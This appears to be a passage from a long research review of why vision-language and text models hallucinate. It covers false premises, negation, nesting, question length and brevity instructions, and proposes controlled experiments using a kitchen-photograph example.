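| Counting | LLaVA-1.6-13B | 0.586 | 0.309 | 0.056 |

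Both kinds of context lengthened the prompt, but context that contradicted the image did far more harm. In the zebra example, LLaVA-1.6-13B answered that there was a zebra in the background, while Qwen-VL and GPT-4o correctly answered that there was none.

The loss from inaccurate context is harder to interpret because *PhD* has no condition that adds harmless text. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, irrelevant context that didn't contradict the image also lowered accuracy on yes-or-no questions, so part of the loss may come from the extra text itself. The exact scores are also out of date, and they varied widely between models even at the time. GPT-4o scored 0.812 overall on a sample of 2,000 questions, while Qwen-VL scored 0.488 on the full set.

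### Separating content from length

Rewrites can cause unsupported claims even when they make a prompt shorter. *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with text-only models that answered questions about a source passage. In the main experiment, Mistral-7B edited the prompts and answered them, while LLaMA-3.1-8B scored the answers for hallucination. The software kept the edit that led to the worst answer, so the results, like those of the fuzzing tests, don't show how often a model fails in ordinary use.

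According to the researchers, one common edit is to ask for detail that the source doesn't contain. For example, a question about Mississippi's role in a historical source became a request to elaborate on the state's secession and its position in the Confederacy. A model that tries to answer has to go beyond the passage. A similar edit for the kitchen photograph would ask the model to explain how the family uses the knife.

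But the most frequent edits removed material. The editor shortened the context in 3,595 cases and removed instructions, such as those against making unsupported claims, in 3,043. It lengthened the context in only 231. These counts don't show which change did the most harm. When the editor rewrote other prompts without feedback, it made the same two cuts in about 80% of them.

Some of the edits also made the question impossible to answer from the passage. Lee and colleagues therefore looked separately at 219 prompts that passed automated checks, including checks that the question was answerable from the source and that the prompt asked for nothing beyond it. Of the answers to these prompts, 89 (41%) still contained unsupported claims. Hallucinations can therefore occur without a false premise or an impossible demand, although the software had selected these prompts for their bad answers.

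In the experiments with images, by contrast, the content of the added words often mattered even when the question's length barely changed or fell. A long question doesn't necessarily produce these particular errors if it has no false premises and asks only for what the image can supply. It may still cause other errors by prompting a longer answer or making the image harder for the model to use.

An experimenter could separate the two effects by changing length and premise independently:

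| Length | No false premise | False premise |
|---|---|---|
| Short | Is there a knife on the table? | What is the knife's handle made of? |
| Long | My sister baked this bread this morning and six guests are coming at noon. Is there a knife on the table? | My sister baked this bread this morning and six guests are coming at noon. What is the knife's handle made of? |

For each answer, a grader would record whether it claims or implies that there is a knife. If length causes the errors, the long questions should produce more of them in both columns. If the premise causes them, the right-hand column should show more errors in both rows. The two could also reinforce each other, so that the false premise causes more errors after the sentence about the sister and her guests than on its own.

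## Which kinds of complexity carry the risk

Besides a false premise, a more complex question may have more words, more deeply nested clauses, a negation or more objects to identify. These features don't all affect errors in the same way. The largest studies of these features used questions without images, so their results apply to multimodal models only if those models handle the language of a question in a similar way.

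### Features of 370,000 questions

In *What Makes a Good Query?*, Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026) looked for features of questions that are associated with wrong answers. They used a language model to check 369,837 queries from 13 text-only datasets for 17 features. One is lack of specificity, which means that the query leaves out details needed to determine its meaning. They also measured each query's length and counted its clauses.

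To estimate the risk, the researchers had GPT-4o answer six paraphrases of each query. They scored the answers mainly by a language model's verdict and partly by overlap in wording. A query was "safe" if none of the six answers counted as a hallucination, "borderline" if one to three did and "risky" if four or more did. This tests correctness, so it doesn't separate made-up content from other mistakes.

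A regression then gave each feature an odds ratio (OR), which links the chance P that a query is risky with and without the feature:

$$\frac{P_{\text{with}}}{1-P_{\text{with}}}=\text{OR}\times\frac{P_{\text{without}}}{1-P_{\text{without}}}$$

The last column of the table applies each ratio to a query that would otherwise have a 20% chance of being risky.

| Feature | Odds ratio | Chance of being risky |
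|---|---|---|
| Lack of specificity | 2.38 | 37% |
| Deeply nested clauses | 1.76 | 31% |
| Negation | 1.36 | 25% |
| Excessive details | 1.28 | 24% |
| Presupposition | 1.06 | 21% |
| Clear intention | 0.85 | 17% |
| Greater length | 0.81 | 17% |
| More clauses | 0.77 | 16% |
| Answerability | 0.33 | 8% |

The ratios for length and number of clauses are per step on a rescaled measure, so only their direction can be compared with the other ratios. The low ratio for presupposition is consistent with false premises being harmful, because most of what ordinary questions take for granted is true.

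Nesting clauses was associated with higher risk, while having more clauses was associated with lower risk. The simple correlations with risk show the same pattern, at 0.16 for nesting and −0.27 for the number of clauses, so the contrast is not just a result of including overlapping features in one regression. How the clauses are arranged seems to matter more than how many there are. "My sister baked this bread. Six guests are coming. Is there a knife on the table?" has three clauses that can be read one at a time. "Is there a knife on the table that the man who baked the bread made?" also has three, but they are nested inside one another.

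How risk changes with query length depends on the task. Risk rose with length when the model had to write an open-ended answer, but stayed low and flat when it had to extract the answer from a passage. Multiple-choice questions were in between. Combining tasks can hide a rise within one of them. Suppose open-ended queries are risky 30% of the time when short and 40% when long, while extraction queries are risky 5% of the time at any length. If 80% of the short queries are open-ended and 80% of the long ones are extraction, the overall rate is 25% for short queries and 12% for long ones. The odds ratios in the table come from a version of the regression that doesn't adjust for dataset or task, so a mixture like this could explain why length appears protective.

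Describing a picture is closer to the open-ended tasks than to the others. If the same pattern holds with images, length would be a greater concern for descriptions than for yes-or-no questions.

### Why these correlations don't show what a rewrite does

Watson and colleagues compared different questions, not different wordings of the same question. People may use nested clauses when they ask about complicated topics, and GPT-4o might fail on those topics however simply the question is worded. Answerability is an extreme case, because an unanswerable question can't be made answerable without changing what it asks.

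The researchers tried to allow for such differences by estimating how likely each query was to have a feature, given its other features and its dataset, and then comparing queries with similar likelihoods. They had enough comparable queries to do this for lack of specificity and nested clauses, but not for answerability or clear intention. The comparison can't account for factors they didn't measure, such as how obscure the topic is. Watson and colleagues describe their results as associations and warn against reading them as causes.

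The risk score is another reason for caution, because it comes from answers to six paraphrases, while the features describe the original wording. A paraphrase may untangle a nested sentence or replace a negation with a positive phrase. Where this happened, the score reflects what the query asks more than how its author worded it.

An experiment could test the effect of rewriting by nesting a question's clauses without adding content, then comparing the answers to the original and nested versions. The complicated-syntax mutation in UniHall is close to this, but Zhou and colleagues did not publish a separate result for it.

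### Rewrites chosen because they caused errors

In *SECA*, Liang, Peng and colleagues (2025) rewrote individual questions to find versions that read naturally and kept the meaning but made models hallucinate. For example, "What is the value of p in 24 = 2p?" becomes "If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p?"

Their test used 347 multiple-choice questions without images, on subjects from law to chemistry. All seven models favoured the right answer to every question in its original wording. The researchers kept the rewrites that made a particular wrong answer most likely, then gave each model 30 attempts per question. An attempt counted as a hallucination if the model chose a wrong option and followed it with a false or unfaithful explanation.

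Llama-3-3B hallucinated at least once in 30 attempts on 48% of the questions with their original wording, and Qwen-2.5-7B on 10%. With the rewrites, these figures rose to 80% and 37%. The rewrites were longer than the originals in most subjects and used more varied vocabulary in nearly all of them. The main exception for length was American history, where the original questions were already wordy. Liang and colleagues suggest that the extra variation obscures what the question is asking.

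This is hard to judge because they compared the successful rewrites with the original questions, not with the rewrites that failed to cause errors. A language model asked to rephrase a short question will often make it longer. If 80% of all rewrites are longer than the original and length has no effect on errors, about 80% of the successful ones will be longer too. Length would be a plausible cause only if the successful rewrites were longer than the unsuccessful ones for the same questions.

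Some of the rewrites may also have changed the meaning. SECA reports almost no such changes, but it measured them with the same model that had filtered the rewrites. When two people judged a sample of question pairs, one rejected 23% of those the model had accepted as equivalent, and the other 32%. An answer marked wrong could therefore be a reasonable answer to a slightly different question.

### Length and difficulty in mathematics

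*Too long; didn't solve* (Cabrera, Saxton-Knight and D'Arcy, 2026) measured the length of 607 new mathematics problems, also without images. Experts wrote the problems so that current models would fail them, and the team rejected or revised any that did not stump Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 in a first round. Five other models then tried each problem five times. GPT-5 failed 42% of the time, GPT-4.1 failed 86% of the time, and the other three failed around 70% of the time.

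The rank correlation between the number of words in a problem and its average failure rate was 0.28. In a regression, the failure rate was 0.118 higher for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of the word count, or about 8 percentage points higher for each doubling of the word count. Cabrera and colleagues report that this slope varied little between models, but its estimated standard deviation is about 0.08, two thirds of the average slope, and five models are too few to establish how much it varies.

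A long problem may simply be harder, since it can contain more conditions that the solver has to use. In the paper, the researchers also counted the words in the step-by-step solution that each problem's author had written. The models never saw these solutions, so the length of a solution could not have confused them. Yet solution length had a correlation of 0.32 with failure, slightly higher than that of problem length. Something about the problems' difficulty must therefore link solution length with failure, and it could do the same for problem length.

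The researchers fitted separate regressions for problem length and solution length. A single regression with both would give a better idea of whether wordy problems cause more failures than concise ones that need equally long solutions. Cabrera and colleagues call the link descriptive and recommend treating length as a possible confounder when comparing models. The outcome they measured was a wrong final number, which can come from an algebra mistake as easily as from an invented fact.

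### When a longer description leaves less to invent

*Tracing Hallucinations in LLM Reasoning for UML Class Diagram Generation* (Rahmanian, Khomh and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite relationship. The researchers had the text-only model DeepSeek-R1 turn written requirements into UML class diagrams, which show the types of object in a piece of software, their attributes and the relations between them. They ran 20 exercises three times each and counted hallucinations by hand in the model's reasoning and in the code for the diagram.

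Exercises with more complex requirements had fewer hallucinations (rank correlation −0.325). The correlation was strongest for departures from the requirements (−0.375), and weaker and not statistically significant for flaws within the reasoning or mismatches between the reasoning and the code. The length of the model's reasoning barely correlated with the number of hallucinations (−0.011).

"Complexity" is a misleading name for what they measured:

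$$\text{complexity}=\frac{0.4S+0.2W+0.2U+0.2C}{10}$$

S is the number of sentences, W the number of words, U the number of different words and C the number of words left after removing common ones such as "the". All four rise as a text gets longer. The formula ignores nesting, and gives one complicated sentence a lower score than the same words split into several simple ones. The result is therefore about length, and it agrees with the negative overall correlation for length that Watson and colleagues found.

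Rahmanian and colleagues tentatively suggest that longer requirements leave the model less to guess because they contain more explicit information. One exercise mentions "new patient information" without listing any, and the model supplied a date of birth and a gender. Listing the patient's details would have made the exercise longer but left the model less to invent. Lack of specificity could have a similar effect in ordinary questions, in which case added words would lower the risk when they supply something the answer needs.

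The sample is too small to support much more than this suggestion. The reported p-value of 0.011 assumes that the 60 runs are independent, but the three runs of each exercise share the same requirements. The same correlation in 20 independent exercises would have a p-value of about 0.16. The researchers also counted some omissions as errors, such as leaving out a required element, and these are not false statements.

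### Several objects in one question

Experiments with images give more direct evidence about the number of things a question asks about. In *Multi-Object Hallucination in Vision Language Models*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2024) marked five objects in a picture with red boxes and asked models to name each one from a list of 50 types, either all in one prompt or each in a separate prompt. In one example with kitchen tools, GPT-4V recognised a whisk next to a knife when the question mentioned a whisk, but called the whisk a fork when it had to name several objects at once.

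The table shows the share of objects that models named correctly when the researchers chose the five at random. The pictures come from the training portions of public datasets, so the models may have seen some of them before. In the middle column, software supplied the layout of the answer and the model filled in only the names.

| Model | Five at once | Five at once, layout supplied | One at a time |
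|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.3% | – | 60.8% |
| GPT-4V | 53.8% | – | 55.9% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 40.0% | 52.8% | 55.1% |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 31.5% | 31.5% | 43.1% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 31.3% | 31.3% | 35.3% |
| MiniCPM-V | 34.8% | 31.6% | 27.4% |

All three LLaVA models were less accurate per object when they had to name five objects at once than when they named one at a time. Chen and colleagues conclude that models hallucinate more when they have to attend to several objects, but GPT-4o and MiniCPM-V were 10.5 and 7.3 percentage points more accurate with five at once. The other objects may have given these two models clues about the scene.

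LLaVA-1.6-34B did worse on the combined question mainly because it had to produce the answer in a required form. It scored about 15 points lower than when naming objects one at a time, but only about 2 points lower when the layout was supplied. The 13-billion-parameter version gained nothing from the layout, so it must have had some other difficulty.

Accuracy also depended heavily on the mix of objects. When LLaVA-1.6-34B had to name five objects at once, it got 86% right if they were all of the same type and 19% if they were all different. Its results were almost the same when it named the objects one at a time, at 87% and 19%, so the gap came from the objects in the mixed sets being harder for this model to identify rather than from the effort of switching between types.

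Later work has extended this kind of test to several pictures. *Fine-Grained Multi Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (2026) varies the reasoning a question requires and how hard the objects are to see, for example because they are small or partly hidden. Adding pictures gives a model more to examine, unlike lengthening a question about one picture.

All the boxed objects in the experiment by Chen and colleagues were present in the image. A question that combines several requests may be riskier if one of them concerns something absent, such as the knife in the kitchen photograph, because the model then has to switch from naming objects to saying that one is missing.

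### "And", "or" and "not"

Logical words can also make a question more complex. In the 2024 workshop paper *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models across Distribution Shifts and Augmentations*, Verma, Saeidi and colleagues altered yes-or-no questions about images by inserting "not", joining two questions with "and" or "or", or doing both. The models they tested are now old, but few studies have tested these words separately.

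The table gives results for photographs. In each cell, the first number is the F1 score for questions whose answer is yes, and the second is the F1 score for questions whose answer is no.

| Question | InstructBLIP | LLaMA-Adapter-V2 | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81 / 81 | 72 / 41 | 43 / 58 |
| With "not" | 44 / 58 | 67 / 11 | 40 / 22 |
| Joined with "and" | 78 / 68 | 69 / 28 | 81 / 77 |
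| Joined with "or" | 72 / 57 | 82 / 76 | 72 / 55 |
| Joined, with "not" | 58 / 57 | 67 / 3 | 70 / 59 |

Inserting "not" lowered all six scores, although it adds only one word. Joining two questions with "and" or "or", which roughly doubles the length, had mixed effects. LLaVA's scores rose sharply with "and", and both of LLaMA-Adapter-V2's scores rose with "or".

Verma and colleagues conclude that complex questions push models towards answering yes. LLaMA-Adapter-V2's results fit this well. On questions that combined joining words with "not", it scored 67 on yes answers and 3 on no answers, close to the 67 and 0 it would have scored by always saying yes. InstructBLIP's results don't fit, because it did better on the no answers when the question contained "not".

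The wording of the negated questions is also ambiguous. For example, if there are no gray balls to the left of the yellow block, the expected answer to "Are there not any gray balls to the left of the yellow block?" is yes, but many English speakers would say, "No, there aren't." A model could therefore interpret the picture correctly and still be marked wrong.

Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *NegVQA*, avoided this ambiguity by offering two possible answers. "Who wrote this book?" became "Who did not write this book?", and the options were the book's author and someone who did not write it. Across 7,379 such questions about images, 20 models were on average 29.7 percentage points less accurate than on the original questions. The best model, Qwen2-VL-72B, fell from 92.2% to 72.7%. The researchers answered 100 of the negated questions themselves and got 89% right, and most of their errors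 came from lacking specialist knowledge.

They suggest that weaker models often overlook the "not". Suppose that a model gets a share a of the original questions right and takes account of the negation in a share q of cases. Its accuracy on the negated questions would be

$$qa+(1-q)(1-a)$$

A model that always overlooks the negation and gets 90% of the original questions right would get only 10% of the negated ones right, so better vision would lower its score on the negated questions. Zhang and colleagues found signs of this in some families of models, where the middle-sized models did worse than both the smallest and the largest. For Qwen2-VL-72B, the formula gives a q of about 77%.

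Negating a question changes its correct answer, so negated questions don't count as lengthened questions here. The errors they produce also aren't necessarily hallucinations in the sense of describing something that isn't there. For example, a model that names the real author when asked who did not write the book may have read the cover correctly.

Other research on logic and images is harder to apply to written answers. *Logic Unseen* (2025) covers nine logical categories, including "and", "or" and negation, but it works with versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text and doesn't write answers.

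### Ranking the features

The table ranks the features by the strength of the evidence linking them to more errors, not by the size of the effect. False premises would be near the top because experiments with images have tested them directly.

| Rank | Feature | Tested with images? | Reason for its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Negation | Yes | Large losses on matched questions in 20 models, though the correct answer changes |
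| 2 | Lack of specificity | No | Strongest link with risk in the query study, and the diagram study offers a plausible reason |
| 3 | Nested clauses | No | Clear link with risk in the query study, but for one model and without controlled rewrites |
| 4 | Number of objects | Yes | Direct comparison on the same objects, but two models improved |
| 5 | "And" and "or" | Yes | Three old models, with gains as well as losses |
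| 6 | Word count | Text-only in these studies | Positive link in mathematics, negative in diagrams, and different across tasks in the query study |

The order of the middle ranks is debatable. Someone who cares only about images could reasonably rank the number of objects second, because the evidence on specificity and nesting comes entirely from text. Word count ranks last either way. Replacing "it" with "the bread knife" makes a question longer and more specific, while inserting "not" adds only one word and can reverse the answer.

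## Ways of asking and answering that lower the risk

Some remedies require access to the model. HalluVL-DPO and SENTINEL retrain it, and the correction for distance changes its stored image vectors. A user can change only the question and the form of the answer, while a developer can also add standing instructions. Adding the right words to a question can raise accuracy, so shortening it isn't always the best change.

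### Details that make a question clearer

"What is he holding?" has no single answer if the picture shows two men. Prasad, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2023), in *Rephrase, Augment, Reason*, tried to repair such questions by adding details from the image. Their method, RepARe, works in four steps:

1. Software picks out the key words in the question. The model writes a caption and a rationale for answering the question, which point to other objects worth checking.
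2. The model describes these objects, and its language component works the details into four new versions of the question.
3. A separate language model discards versions that contradict the original.
4. The vision-language model answers the original and the remaining versions, and the software keeps the answer with the highest probability.

In one example, "Why would you use this bag?" became "Why would you use this suitcase packed on both sides?"

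The table shows the largest gain in accuracy for each family of models, in percentage points. VQAv2 has general questions about photographs, A-OKVQA has questions that also need outside knowledge, and VizWiz has questions that visually impaired people asked about their own photographs.

| Model family | VQAv2 | A-OKVQA | VizWiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 3.9 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 3.0 | 6.4 | 7.9 |
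| LLaVA-1.5 | 1.1 | 3.6 | 2.4 |

Rewording doesn't explain these gains. BLIP-2's accuracy on VQAv2 was 62.6% with the original questions, 62.9% with paraphrases that added no details, and 66.4% with RepARe's questions, even though answers were selected in the same way for the paraphrases as for RepARe's questions. RepARe's questions were also more complex, as measured by the distance between grammatically related words, so extra complexity can come with better answers when it carries useful information.

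The experiment measured accuracy, so we don't know how many hallucinations the method prevented. It could also introduce some, because the added details come from the model's own descriptions. The filter in step 3 compares each new version with the original question, not with the image. If the model's caption mentions a knife that isn't in the image, the knife could end up in the question as a false premise.

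In *Rephrase and Respond*, a text-only method, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 clarify each question by rephrasing and expanding it before answering. They had noticed that GPT-4 sometimes misread "Was Mother Teresa born on an even month?", taking an even month to mean one with an even number of days. Average accuracy across ten tasks rose from 65.0% to 89.8%, and four other wordings of the instruction gave averages of 87% to 89%.

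Clearer questions may not explain all of this improvement. One of the largest gains, from 21% to 87%, was on joining the last letters of four names, a task with little ambiguity. Rephrasing makes the model write more before it answers, which may have helped it work through the names one at a time.

It is uncertain whether models from 2025 and 2026 would gain as much from either method. LLaVA-1.5, the newest of the three families that Prasad and colleagues tested, gained the least on all three sets of questions. Deng and colleagues found the reverse with text, where GPT-4 gained more than the weaker GPT-3.5 and Vicuna. More recent experiments give only indirect evidence. Rephrasing barely changed GPT-5's accuracy in *OpenView*, but that rephrasing wasn't meant to add information. Adeyemi and colleagues made questions less clear by removing small words, and accuracy fell even with recent models.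 Clear wording therefore still matters, but this doesn't show that rewriting an already clear question would help.

### Clarification and padding

Added words clarify a question if they rule out a wrong reading or direct the model to the relevant part of the image. Suppose a user asks about the kitchen photograph, "What is next to it?" Changing "it" to "the cup" makes clear which object the user means. Adding "Six guests are coming at noon" is padding, because the question remains just as ambiguous.

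Which added details are useful depends partly on the model. Saying that a suitcase is packed on both sides seems redundant to a person who can see it, but Prasad and colleagues suggest that such redundancy may help a model. A user can safely add only details that are certain. "The cup beside the knife" is more specific than "the cup", but it assumes that there is a knife.

### One question at a time

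If the parts of a compound question don't depend on each other, the user can ask each one in a new conversation, so that an error in one answer can't affect the next. If a later part depends on an earlier one, the user has to ask them in order and use the earlier answer in the later question.

*Multi-Object Hallucination in Vision Language Models* tested splitting a question into independent parts by comparing models' accuracy when naming five objects at once and when naming them separately. Splitting helped the LLaVA models but made GPT-4o and MiniCPM-V less accurate, so it doesn't always help, even when the parts are independent.

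*Self-Questioning Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a model trained to ask and answer its own sub-questions before giving a final answer. On 500 questions from A-OKVQA, it got 69 right that the original model had missed, but missed 42 that the original model had got right. The net gain of 27 questions, or 5.4 percentage points, is larger than chance alone would usually produce. Some of the gain may come from training on questions of the same kind, so prompting a model without this training to split questions might help less.

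Sub-questions helped with counting and identifying materials but made answers worse on questions about colours and activities, which the model could often answer in one step. Some sub-questions only restated the original and drew nothing new from the image. For "What sport is being played?", for example, the model might generate "What game is this?" In many of the failures, a sub-answer contained the right concept but the model then rephrased it so that it no longer matched the expected answer, so these failures aren't necessarily hallucinations.

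Whether splitting pays off depends on how reliable the first answer is. Let a be the chance that the first answer is right, r the chance that the final answer is right when the first one is, and w the chance that it is right when the first one is wrong. Overall accuracy is then

$$ar+(1-a)w$$

Splitting helps only if this is higher than the accuracy of asking everything at once.

Results from a related task show how often a first step fails and how that affects the final answer. The system in *Show Me the Answer* (2026) first finds the relevant part of a dashboard of charts, then locates the answer within it. The first step was right in 376 of 414 cases. The system succeeded in 60.1% of these, compared with 36.8% of the 38 cases where the first step was wrong. Because first-step errors were uncommon, 150 of the system's 174 failures came after a correct first step. Harder sub-questions would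 produce more early errors. *Reasoning is All You Need for Video Generalization* (2025) gives examples in which wrong answers to sub-questions about a video led to a wrong answer to the main question.

Splitting a question looks most promising when it assumes an object is present. The user can first ask "Is there a knife on the table?" and ask about its handle only if the answer is yes. In the HalluScope results, InternVL3.5-8B denied plausible absent objects more often when asked about them directly than when a question assumed they were present. Asking first would therefore have prevented many of the errors. It would also have ruled out few questions about real objects, because the model confirmed nearly all the objects that were present. However, these results come from separate questions, and the two steps were not tested in sequence. A wrong yes at the first step could also make the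 model more likely to describe the handle.

### Asking for a short answer

Telling a model to answer briefly limits the number of claims it makes. In *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) used such an instruction to train LLaVA-1.5. They wanted to avoid a fault of an earlier model, InstructBLIP, which replied only "yes" when asked whether a picture was unusual and told to explain in detail. InstructBLIP had been trained on a mixture of long and short answers without a clear signal for which to give.

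The remedy was to add one sentence to training questions with short answers: "Answer the question using a single word or phrase." Because this sentence appears with short answers and not with ordinary conversations, the model can learn to answer briefly when the prompt includes it. When asked the colour of a man's shirt, the model replied "The man is wearing a yellow shirt" without the added sentence and "Yellow" with it.

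The instruction also improved scores on MME, the yes-or-no test. The original LLaVA scored 809.6. Training on VQAv2 questions raised this to 1,197.0, and adding the instruction to those questions raised it to 1,323.8, so most of the gain came from the VQAv2 questions. On MM-Vet, which has free-form answers, the score fell slightly with the instruction, from 27.7 to 26.3.

Limiting a model to one word can still produce a false answer, and it can rule out the correct one. If a user asks for one word describing what a knife's handle is made of, and the image contains no knife, "Wood" fits the request better than "There is no knife."

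Text-only models showed a related problem in *Phare*, a set of safety tests by Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025). They took questions from satirical articles and other unreliable sources. One question was which country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions after an election, although there is no such plan. They gave the models neutral instructions, no instructions, or a request for an answer that was concise, brief or "in a few words". They then used three models to judge whether each answer presented the false story as true.

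Instructions to be brief significantly affected 11 of the 17 models and lowered resistance to misinformation by up to 20%. The affected models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash showed no significant effect. The analysis compares the 446 brief prompts and 430 neutral ones as separate groups, so it doesn't show how many questions changed from a correct answer to a false one.

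Dora (2025), in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, offers the explanation that rebuttals need more room than false answers, so a model that must be brief has to choose between a short invention and an unhelpful refusal. This is plausible for a conspiracy theory that needs careful correction, but some rebuttals are short, such as "No such plan exists." Models may also treat a demand for brevity as a demand for only the requested fact. Allowing one short sentence of correction would help distinguish these explanations.

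The first Phare study left out reasoning models. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) describes a later round that included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Reasoning models were better at refuting false claims the user stated outright, but no better when the question was leading or contained a subtle false premise. The announcement doesn't give separate results for brief answers, so the effect of brevity on these models is unknown.

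For questions about images, limiting the answer to one sentence may work better than limiting it to one word, because a sentence has room to correct a false premise. "There is no knife on the table" answers the question "Is there a knife on the table?" and also corrects a question that assumes there is one.

### Letting the model say it can't tell

A missing object and an unanswerable question need different replies. If the user asks whether there is a knife on the table, and the photograph shows the whole table without one, the model should answer no. If the user asks whether there is a knife in a closed drawer, the model should say that the picture doesn't show what is inside. Explicitly telling the model that it may give either reply counters the pressure to give a positive answer.

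In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of an evidence instruction, which required the model, rather than only allowing it, to refuse and explain why if the image didn't provide enough evidence or the answer was uncertain. They used 900 questions that can't be answered from the image, including questions with false premises, vague descriptions or missing context. For comparison, they tested a safety instruction of similar length, which told the model to refuse dangerous requests and answer harmless ones normally.

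The table shows the share of questions that each model refused to answer.

| Model | No instruction | Evidence instruction, before question | Evidence instruction, after question | Safety instruction, before question | Safety instruction, after question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 13.9% | 40.9% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 24.2% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.6% | 65.4% | 57.3% | 32.9% | 26.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.7% | 65.0% | 79.9% | 33.1% | 32.3% |

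The evidence instruction raised refusals by 19 to 45 percentage points. The safety instruction usually had a much smaller effect, so the extra words alone don't explain the rise. The best position for the evidence instruction depended on the model. The two InternVL3 models refused more often when it came before the question, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused more often when it came after.

A refusal doesn't prove that the model has identified what is missing. The model may refuse without giving a reason, or express doubt and then answer anyway. About a third of the questions were also subjective or philosophical, so the results don't directly measure a reduction in invented objects. Suresh and colleagues did not measure how often the instruction made models refuse questions they could have answered.

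Giving a model the option to mark questions as unanswerable can lead it to reject nearly all ordinary questions too. In *VisionTrap* (2025), researchers told models to use this option only when appropriate. LLaVA correctly marked 96.7% of the unanswerable questions, but it did so by marking nearly every question, including almost all of the 1,000 ordinary ones from VQAv2.

*Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) measured how often models' abstentions were warranted (precision) and how often models abstained when caution was called for (recall). On spatial questions, some models abstained often but in the wrong cases. Others were too selective, abstaining more precisely but missing most of the difficult cases. No model exceeded 55% on both measures.

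The value of an instruction therefore depends on how often people ask unanswerable questions. Let u be the share of such questions, g the rise in correct refusals and c the rise in unnecessary ones. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the instruction helps when

$$ug>(1-u)c$$

If 5% of questions are unanswerable and the instruction raises correct refusals on those questions by 30 percentage points, it would do more harm than good if it also made the model refuse more than about 1.6% of the answerable questions. In medicine, where an invented finding may be worse than a refusal, a higher rate of mistaken refusals could be acceptable.

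To test whether a model declines unanswerable questions without also refusing answerable ones, a developer needs questions of both kinds that are otherwise similar. *Dr. No* (2026) describes MM-UPD, a benchmark that pairs questions this way.

### Repairing the kitchen question

The following example is an illustration, not the output of a tested model.

| Version | Question | Answer it invites |
|---|---|---|
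| Padded | My sister baked this bread this morning and six guests are coming at noon. Is the knife beside it sharp enough, and what else could I put out? | The serrated knife should cut the crust well. You could also put out the apples and the butter next to the cup. |
| Repaired, first part | Is there a knife on the table? Answer in one sentence, and say so if the picture doesn't show enough to tell. | No, there is no knife on the table. |
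| Repaired, second part | Which foods can you see on the table? | I can see a loaf of bread and red apples. |

The model invents a knife and some butter when it answers the padded question. The reworded version asks whether there is a knife instead of assuming there is one, asks about the food separately, and leaves out the sister and the guests. It also lets the model say that something is absent or that it can't tell.

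After establishing what is on the table, the user could mention the number of guests in a question where it is useful, such as "What could I serve six people with bread and apples?" The model could still answer the revised questions falsely, but each answer is easier to check against the photograph.

### A controlled test of longer questions

Testing whether longer questions cause errors requires several versions of each question, all with the same image and correct answer. The table gives a set for the kitchen photograph. The last two versions have 18 words each.

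| Version | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Is there a knife on the table? | Starting point |
| Reworded | Can you see a knife on the table? | Change of wording alone |
| Padded | My sister is coming to visit us early on Monday morning. Is there a knife on the table? | Added length |
| Nested | Is there, on the table at which the people who live in this house eat breakfast, a knife? | Added complexity at the same length |

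The padding here leaves out bread because the model might associate it with knives. The additions must not reveal the answer either. *Evaluating VQA in Vision Language Models using Cooperative Principles* (2026) similarly requires a model that writes modified questions to add a single attribute, keep everything else the same, and neither change nor hint at the expected answer. A person should still check the results, because a model may break these rules.

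If E is the error rate for each version, the total change from the original question to the nested one has three parts:

$$E_{\text{nested}}-E_{\text{original}}=(E_{\text{reworded}}-E_{\text{original}})+(E_{\text{padded}}-E_{\text{reworded}})+(E_{\text{nested}}-E_{\text{padded}})$$

Suppose the error rates are 10% for the original questions, 12% for the reworded ones, 15% for the padded ones and 21% for the nested ones. Rewording then accounts for 2 percentage points, added length for 3 and nesting for 6. Testing several examples of each version would make it less likely that a single phrase caused the difference.

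The experimenter should run every version of the question twice, once with a free answer and once with the added instruction "Answer yes or no." Longer answers can't explain any rise in errors under the second condition. Versions that ask for a list can only be run with a free answer, because the instruction would override the request.

For the free answers, the experimenter should record length, relevance and both hallucination rates. To find the claim-level rate, a grader has to split each answer into separate statements. FaithScore, described in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026), splits answers into small facts to check against the image. Comparing the two rates would help show whether longer questions only add claims or also make each claim less reliable.

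Graders also need a rule for hedged answers. *TRAPSBench* (2026), a test with physics videos, counts "I'm not entirely sure, but it appears to go left" as an answer because the model still commits to a direction. By the same rule, "There may be a knife behind the bread" commits to neither presence nor absence, so graders could put it in a separate category for unclear answers.

Unedited photographs are safer than pictures from which someone has erased an object. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) describes a benchmark that makes questions about tables unanswerable by blanking out cells. A simple classifier could identify the unanswerable cases from the image alone with over 99% accuracy. Erasing an object from a photograph might leave similar clues.

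A handful of examples is too few to show whether padding a question causes more errors than rewording it. If, for example, 8% of questions go wrong only when padded and 4% only when reworded, an experimenter would need about 590 different questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Results from questions that share an image aren't independent, so the analysis should group them by image, as Suresh and colleagues did.
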